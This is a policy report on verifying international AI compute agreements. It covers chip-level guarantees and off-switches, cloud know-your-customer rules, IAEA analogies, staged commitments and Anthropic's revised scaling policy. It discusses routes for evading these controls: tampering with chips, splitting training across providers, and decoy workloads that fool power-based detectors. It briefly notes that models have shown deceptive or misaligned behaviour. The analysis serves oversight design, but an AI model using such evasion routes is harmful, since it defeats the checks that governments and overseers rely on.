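A simple licence either permits a chip's work or forbids it. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let the chip enforce more detailed rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

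*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which a second processor, the "guarantee processor", sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in both directions. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone breaks in, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside and can also be set to burn out tiny fuses that the AI chip needs.

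To enforce a cap on training, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording how much computation went into them. The next chip's processor adds its own chip's computation and passes the receipt on. By the end of training, the receipts add up to the total for the model, however many chips took part. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the processors would block the step that exceeded it.

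The parties change the rules by sending an update, which the processor installs only if the right combination of parties has signed it. A chip stops working if it goes too long without an update, for example three months, so owners cannot avoid a new rule by not installing it.

The same equipment could report violations without preventing them. That would give the rule-makers less power over owners, but an owner who cheated could finish a forbidden run before anyone responded. A third option is a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock early, and can prove to others that the lock is in place. If rivals promised to renew their commitments well before they ran out, a missed renewal would give early warning that one of them planned to leave.

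FlexHEG can only enforce distinctions that appear in the computation. A search for software flaws, for example, looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

### What engineers have built so far

The H100 seems to have the basic features that a firmware licence needs. According to Nvidia's public documents, it rejects firmware without the right signature and blocks rollbacks to older versions. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG as needing research and development, its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

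Engineers have tested some of the parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* cites a prototype, built on existing secure chips, that tests a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Petrie and Aarne mention another prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside.

The most detailed newer design is Petrie's 2025 off-switch, which spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own permission to keep working. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 security circuits would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

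Commercial practice in 2026 is less ambitious than chip licensing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports government audits, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, but it only reports on chips. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, as James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Such an order depends on the company obeying it, which may be enough within the United States but would not work on a foreign rival.

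People who draft treaties are more likely to call for hardware controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include limits on communication between chips, four include kill switches and three include firmware licences. Seven include on-site inspectors.

### Existing chips and years of delay

Built-in hardware would not help with chips that already exist. A firmware update could bring some of them under a licence if their owners installed it, and Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Smugglers and states with secret programmes would have no reason to install it.

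Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would then remain competitive. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimates imply that built-in hardware can no longer meet that date.

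Retrofitting would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card through which each chip communicates. However, an owner may find it easier to disconnect a separate part than a circuit inside the chip.

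Manufacturers also need a reason to spend money on chip security. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government promise companies better access to export markets if they build in specified security features. It estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

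### Security against the owner

A licence built into a chip has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who has physical possession and plenty of time, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In the first, owners will spend little on an attack and greatly fear discovery. In the second, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In the third, the owner is a hostile state that may not care who finds out. If inspectors can visit, a chip that shows marks of tampering may be enough. Against an openly hostile state, the chip has to disable itself before the attack succeeds, and no one has shown that an AI chip can do this reliably.

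Chip protections can be imperfect and still prevent large training runs. Petrie's 2025 design aims to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, so the design succeeds if unlocking each chip costs more than that. A flaw that unlocks every chip at little extra cost is a greater danger. A single faulty firmware release could create such a flaw, and owners could keep exploiting it by never installing the fix.

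CNAS recommends introducing controls on chips gradually, starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, and public prizes for people who find flaws. Starting with exports seems right, because a failure there would leave some smuggled chips usable, while the same failure under a treaty could give one side a secret lead.

### Abuse by whoever holds the keys

A government that controlled the only signing key could shut down the AI chips of a company it disliked, or those of another country's whole AI industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states will refuse to give anyone that much power over them. A firm with the key could use it against competitors, and detailed metering could expose customers' trade secrets. An attacker might also try to destroy the keys, which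 would permanently disable every chip that depended on them, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries.

Multi-party signing is the main safeguard against such abuse, but its value depends on who signs. Six signatures from one government's close allies would not reassure its rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds a "bill of rights", a set of permitted uses that continue even without a licence. Small clusters could keep running, as could work the authorities had already approved as safe. Mistakes in these permanent permissions are very hard to correct, so if an approved model later proved dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw it.

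General rules are also harder to abuse than individual licences, because it is difficult to target one owner with a rule that applies to every chip. To prevent abuse, the FlexHEG design keeps the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Publishing chip designs would let outsiders look for hidden surveillance or control functions, but it would not prove that the factory followed those designs. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering between design and production. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips but might still fail to recognise a well-hidden backdoor.

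Built-in licences suit exports and domestic regulation better than an agreement between rivals, at least for now. A buyer in the Gulf may accept some dependence on the US government in return for chips it could not otherwise get. China has less reason to accept it, and two states that distrust each other's factories may find it easier to examine simple devices outside the chip together. Any state that can make its own AI chips could also leave a licensing scheme gradually by producing chips without the feature. That limits how far others could abuse the licence keys, but it also means inspectors would still have to monitor the factories.

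## Cloud access and shared benefits in return for inspection

A company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer at any time without special chips, because it keeps the hardware. It also records how much each customer uses for billing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with exports, where a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster that the seller can no longer see or control.

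At the speeds assumed earlier, a customer with 30,000 chips completes about 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A provider that took a week to suspend access after a violation would allow the customer to complete only about 7% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time. But a customer that had already downloaded its trained model could keep using it elsewhere after the suspension.

### Know-your-customer checks, step by step

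Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity, under rules known as know-your-customer (KYC). Egan and Heim propose similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power:

1. The customer proves its identity. It names its directors and beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and the provider checks these names against official registries and sanctions lists.
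2. The customer declares what it will use the computing power for and names anyone it will sublet to.
3. The provider converts the customer's chip-hours into FLOP. Full checks begin before the total reaches the compute threshold.
4. The provider compares actual use with the declared purpose. A customer that said it would only run models, for example, should not show signs of training one.
5. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unexplained funding or close ties to a country of concern.
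6. If the customer has broken a rule, the provider refuses or suspends service.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds milder responses to the last step, such as reducing the number of chips the customer can use while an investigation continues. It would also apply the rules to companies that train models in their own data centres, because the scheme would otherwise miss much of the most advanced work. These companies would be checking themselves, so a regulator would need its own access to the records.

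The threshold is easy to calculate but easy to evade. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second needs at least 28 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a provider could safely ignore customers that use less. However, at a realistic 40% efficiency, the same run takes 69 million chip-hours, so a developer could divide it equally among three providers, use 23 million at each, and stay below the threshold at all of them.

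Cloud customers could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting their work among providers, much as bank customers split up transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice that became a crime called structuring. Providers could look for this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Sending the records to a regulator would probably be simpler. Even that may not be enough if the customer might be a front for a state. For that case, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a single actor could be coordinating all of a provider's customers.

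The banking rules also needed penalties before they worked. Egan and Heim describe low compliance from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compliance has since become expensive, costing American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A cloud scheme should cost far less, because only a few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

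### What a provider can tell without reading the data

According to Heim and colleagues, billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to establish how much computation a large job used and whether it was training or inference. Without seeing the customer's code or data, the cloud provider can't tell what the training data contained or whether the customer ran a required safety test. For the same reason, it can close an account but can't block one particular model. Confidential computing, which uses the sealed processor environments described earlier, might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

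Tests support the claim about training and inference, at least for customers who are not trying to deceive anyone. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The step in which the chip updates the model's weights made training especially easy to recognise. An outside power probe is also harder to fool than the chip's own usage reports, which an operator can falsify.

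Deliberate imitation is a bigger problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training workloads, and all five scored as training. One was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular waves. Another was a decoy that performs the weight update and then discards the result, so Gargiulo's method might also mistake it for training. Real training in which the chips did not work in step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 under two of the three detection rules, compared with 1.00 for the inference in waves.

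A suspicious power pattern is therefore a good reason to question a customer, as a bank would about an odd transaction, but a poor reason to cut off the customer's access automatically. An operator could also run decoys until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators could detect training split across providers if each machine's workload could be classified. Detecting split training would then also depend on how reliable these classifiers are.

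### What the law requires at the end of 2026

For years, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

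The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre knowing that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies.

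Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the AI Diffusion Rule. That is about 760 H100s, which would take just over a year to complete 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% efficiency. The rule adds up computing power across data centres that are linked to work as one. A customer that rented that amount from each of ten unlinked centres could in theory finish in 38 days, although slow connections between them would make training difficult. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on how this aggregation works.

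The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Data centre operators may find this exemption hard to apply because it depends on what the customer's software does, which billing records do not show.

Rules for data centres inside the United States are weaker. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the proposal's provisions on AI training. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let providers report suspected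 misuse voluntarily. The House has passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on model developers, not on the companies that rent out chips. A separate EU energy rule may also be useful to verifiers. Heim and colleagues note that it requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance. That threshold is a twentieth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, but the operators supply the figures themselves.

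The American rule applies according to who the customer is and who owns it, not whether it develops AI safely. An American company could use the same overseas data centre for a reckless training run without triggering the rule. Making access depend on conduct would require a different bargain.

### Certified countries and Chips for Peace

The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines one version of such a bargain. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before providing the computing power. Governments could then restrict large-scale access to certified developers from participating jurisdictions. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

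In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a certifying body would check whether a state's laws and regulators hold its AI developers to agreed standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how states oversee their airlines. Participating states would withhold chips from uncertified jurisdictions and ban imports of AI-reliant products from them. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to press their governments to get certified.

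The import ban is the weakest part because a customs officer can recognise a chip but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Certification could also reward good laws that nobody enforces, so the body would need to test individual data centres as well as read legislation.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more emphasis on rewards. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and prevent non-members from undermining either effort. Their control of the chip supply chain gives them the means to do this. The two proposals could be combined, with certification used to decide who qualifies for the benefits. Current law already includes a small example, the approvals for foreign data centres described earlier, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User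 Authorization* (2024) created.

### The nuclear precedent

O'Keefe's title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. The proposal led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) and keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

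*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 IAEA tools for possible use in AI and discussed three in detail.

- **Open-source monitoring: high feasibility.** The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Researchers could build an AI version without any government's consent.
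- **Voluntary reporting: medium feasibility.** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI companies already publish reports on their models and could add computing use, incidents and outside audits, but only if they chose to.
- **Physical inventories: low feasibility.** Nuclear operators must list all the material at a site. Data centres could list their chips and other hardware in the same way, but no international body has the power to make them.

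The last rating reflects politics more than technology, since counting declared chips is among the easiest checks for an inspector with access. The IAEA's practice of comparing state declarations, inspection results and outside information also transfers well to AI, and Krawec recommends it.

Tools that depend on measuring nuclear material do not work for AI. An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a finished computation leaves no comparable material to weigh, so inspectors have to rely on compute accounting instead.

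Krawec leaves the incentive to future research. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme gives member states technology, materials and training as long as they remain in good standing. Nobody has yet worked out an AI equivalent in comparable detail.

### Whether the benefits are large enough

Suppose a country receives benefits worth B a year while it complies, could gain g from a year of secret cheating, and permanently loses the benefits if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if B ≥ (1 − δ)g/(δp), where δ is the country's annual discount factor and p is the chance of detection each year. With δ = 0.9 and p = 25%, B has to be at least 44% of g. If the country would keep half the benefits after being cut off, B has to be twice as large, or 89% of g, so deterrence depends on how much of the benefit can be withdrawn as well as on its total value.

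| Benefit | What the supplier can withdraw | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's servers | All further use | Answers already received |
| Rented computing time | All further use | Models already trained |
| Chips | Future shipments, and full capacity if the chips need licences | The chips |
| Model weights | Nothing | A working copy of the model |

Recipients will tend to prefer the options at the bottom of the table, and suppliers those at the top, because suppliers can more easily withdraw the ones at the top. A hospital system that depends on a foreign model could stop working if the supplier cut off access during an unrelated trade dispute. Guaranteed service periods and jointly controlled data centres would reduce this risk.

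A country will also join only if it values the benefits more than the burden of inspection and any AI development it gives up. Countries without a frontier programme are the easiest to persuade because they give up little. China would be much harder to persuade, as its reluctance to import H200s suggests. The bargain is therefore more likely to stop new competitors from emerging, and to prevent the use of third countries to evade rules, than to slow the two leaders.

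### Whether sharing spreads dangerous capability

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI chips carry a similar risk, since the same chips can train a medical model or one that helps with cyberattacks. Sharing finished models through the supplier's servers limits this risk, because the supplier can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Some risk remains, but a country that can use good models cheaply has less reason to build its own. For most recipients, access to models is probably the best place to start, and suppliers can provide chips once inspections have a record of working.

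### The fear of a cartel

After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to coordinate their controls, and many developing countries came to see it as a club that protected its members' advantage. States outside the leading group could see an AI bargain the same way when the states that set its terms also sell the chips, own the largest cloud companies and decide who has complied.

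The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian operator may therefore need a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. The bureau can argue that American companies are easier to punish, but to the Malaysian operator the rule still looks like protection for its competitor.

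Supporters of certification reply that every jurisdiction, including the United States, would face the same standards. That answers the charge only if the certifying body could refuse a leading state, which would be hard if that state supplied most of the chips. Banking offers some encouragement that rules written by a small group of countries can spread widely. Egan and Heim recount that in 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering. Financial intelligence units from 166 jurisdictions now cooperate through a related network. However, many of the countries that now follow the standards had no part in writing the first version.

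Outsiders would have better reason to trust an AI bargain if they helped set the standards, could appeal against a failed inspection, and received a stated amount of computing time instead of a general promise to share. The leading states would also have to accept inspections of their own data centres. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept the safeguards it imposes on its other members, and a similar exemption for the United States and China would leave the most advanced AI development outside the scheme.

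## Commitments made in stages or conditional on others

The United States and China are unlikely to open their most advanced AI development to inspection in a single step, because each would give up a great deal before seeing what the other gave up. Negotiators can reduce that risk by splitting a commitment into stages or making it conditional on events. AI companies face the same problem with their competitors, and most of the practical experience with such commitments so far comes from them.

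An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. A reciprocal commitment takes effect once there is good evidence that others are meeting a stated standard. In a staged commitment, the parties divide a concession into steps and take each one only after verifying the previous one.

| Form | Trigger | Check | Action | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then | A model reaches a stated capability | Tests of the model | Add safeguards, or delay until they are ready | The safeguards prove adequate, or an escape clause applies |
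| Reciprocal | Others meet a stated standard | Evidence of their conduct | Match them | Others stop complying, or stop showing that they comply |
| Staged | The other side completes its last step | Inspection of that step | Take the next step | A failed check halts or reverses the process |

A company can carry out an if-then commitment by testing its own models, but a reciprocal commitment also requires it to know what its competitors are doing, which is much harder without verification.

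### Why smaller steps need less detection

In the high-stakes version of the repeated game, a state that cheated in secret gained 17 units at once, and the verifier needed about a 0.94 chance per period of catching it. Suppose negotiators divide the same deal into ten equal steps and the value of continued restraint stays at 2 units per period. Cheating on one step then gains 1.7 units, and the condition for restraint becomes

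p ≥ (0.1 × 1.7) / (0.9 × 2) ≈ 0.09.

The required chance of detection falls to a tenth of its earlier value because the cheater still risks losing the whole deal, but for a tenth of the gain. This works only if the other side would end the whole deal over a small breach. If it would suspend only the affected tenth, the cheater would also lose only a tenth as much, and the required chance would return to 0.94.

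Completed steps must also be hard to undo. Suppose a state takes a tenth of its chips out of use in each step. If inspectors destroy those chips, the state can gain at most 1.7 from cheating on any single step. If the state only switches them off, it can switch them all back on after the tenth step and gain the full 17. The chance of detection needed to deter this rises by about 0.09 with each step until it reaches 0.94. Reversible steps therefore give the parties time to improve their inspections, but the final arrangement needs checks as good as those for a deal made all at once.

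If a deal is a series of one-off exchanges, a party that cheats at the last step has no future benefit to lose, so even certain detection won't deter it. A party that expects cheating at the last step also has less reason to be honest at the step before. The usual remedy is a benefit that continues after the last step, such as a supply of chips or the other side's continued restraint.

Some concessions can't be divided. A developer that has promised to keep a model's weights secret can break the promise completely with one upload, which nobody can reverse.

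Capabilities may also jump between steps. If a new algorithm raised the gain from cheating on the next step from 1.7 to 10, the required chance of detection would rise from 0.09 to 0.56. The parties could reassess the stakes before each step, but slow steps leave more time for unexpected jumps. Ten steps with three months of verification each would take two and a half years. The pause in Gan's main example became too expensive to monitor after only 18.9 months. Four steps would take one year but would require a 0.24 chance of detection.

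### If-then commitments and company safety frameworks

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In the main example, the "tripwire" capability is advising a malicious person without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model had this capability would have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice from it and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights. Until the developer could do both, it should not release or even store the model.

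People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this promise, because it provides safeguards for those who expect the model soon, and those who think it is far off expect to pay for little more than testing.

Testing is difficult because the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build a weapon with and without the model's help, is too dangerous. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well hasn't necessarily reached it. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

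By 2024, three leading companies had published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI rated risks from "low" to "critical". It would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained above "high". Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause release or development, or add other protections. It would choose safeguards case by case. Anthropic set required safeguards for each level of capability. Sixteen companies also promised to publish frameworks, and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set.

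Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. The provisions on pausing had less influence. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that regulation has not come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

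One objection is that people get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that models have since done this, or come close, without a pause. Writing the trigger down in advance is meant to prevent this, but a company can rewrite its commitment before the trigger applies.

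### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also described the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

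Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to a clause in the first version of the policy for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be binding.

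On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment. The new text separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The recommendations now include security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

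Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls public but nonbinding. As Williams and Freund explain, the company's old policy started with a commitment to strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

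Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

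In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A longer laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that governments would act as dangerous capabilities approached, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
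- **Feasibility.** A single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. A report by RAND describes its own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, added that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable calls. Still, any developer that tests its own models under an if-then commitment has a reason to avoid a positive result, which is a strong argument for outside testers.

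Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new reports relied mostly on the company's own account. On balance, though, they preferred an honest statement to a commitment they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

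In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In November, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company can therefore still slow down on its own, but competitors and the public can no longer predict when it will.

### Whether verification of competitors would have changed the decision

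Some evidence suggests that verification would have helped. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors control their risks, or even how capable their unreleased models are. A promise to pause that depended on such facts could therefore commit the company to a sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. Reliable evidence about competitors would remove much of that objection.

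Karnofsky rejects the idea that the race is mainly a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Verification would only have confirmed that these companies were still racing. It would not have clarified the biological tests or made the highest security standard achievable.

Verifying competitors' behaviour would therefore probably not have been enough to save the unilateral pause commitment. It could have supported a stronger reciprocal commitment if the laggards had a reason to join, such as a law or continued access to chips. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). If they meant it, not knowing what the others are doing is now a larger part of the problem than it was in February.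 But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so better evidence would be more likely to lead to a shared limit on the pace of development than to a pause.

### Promises that wait for others

The revised policy contains reciprocal commitments in an appendix on competitors. The most demanding one applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a "highly capable" model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay development and release until it could do so. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team.

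Under a second commitment, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay as needed to make its own safe, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. Under a third, it would make a serious effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is much better and costs no more to adopt, though it would not necessarily delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix with the same title.

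The first commitment depends on whether a competitor has contained catastrophic risk, which is especially hard to verify because it is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic would be the judge. By contrast, an outsider with the right equipment could check whether a competitor was running a large training job. Training compute is a cruder measure of safety, but competitors would find it much easier to tell when a commitment tied to it applied.

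If every company adopted Anthropic's wording, each could wait for evidence that the others had acted, and none would have to go first. Companies could avoid this with a promise that takes effect on a fixed date after enough of them have signed it. They would give up little by signing early, because nobody has to slow down until the others are bound too, and verifiers could concentrate on whether the signatories keep their word.

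The difficulty is deciding how many companies must sign before the commitment takes effect. Suppose each of five leading companies has an independent 80% chance of signing. A commitment that needs all five has only a 33% chance of taking effect, and any one company can block it. If four are enough, the chance rises to 74%, but those four may have to slow down while the fifth carries on. Requiring all five is safer if a single holdout could take a decisive lead.

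### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, combine an if-then trigger with a response from the whole industry. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
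3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pausing scheme can rely on public pressure, contracts or law. In the voluntary version, companies publish their test results and critics press them to pause, but no one can force them to. In the contractual version, companies agree to penalties for failing to pause, though a company with a very profitable model might pay the fine and keep working. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalties to revenue. In the legal version, a regulator would order the pause, fine companies that ignored it and decide when work could resume.

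They think the most promising version for the near term is another kind of contract, in which all the companies hire the same auditor. The auditor tests everyone's models, tells the other companies when a model fails, and decides when they may resume. Its access to the models also lets it verify part of the pause. The auditor would need to confirm that companies release the same model it tested. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 shows that the audited version differed from the released one.

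Even with an auditor, companies could abuse the scheme. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold competitors back, and a company that had fallen behind might want one to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms on small models during a pause, then apply the improvements all at once when it ended. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow research into new capabilities as well as the release of models. A slowdown in research would be much harder to verify than an absence of large training runs.

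### Antitrust limits on joint pauses

Competition law may forbid any agreement between companies to pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and makes them void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence if they find that an agreement harms competition.

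They suggest several ways to lower the legal risk. Companies could each promise to pause without discussing it with one another. They could report dangerous capabilities without mentioning their plans, or leave all communication to an auditor. They could sign separate agreements with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They should also avoid retaliating against companies that refuse to take part.

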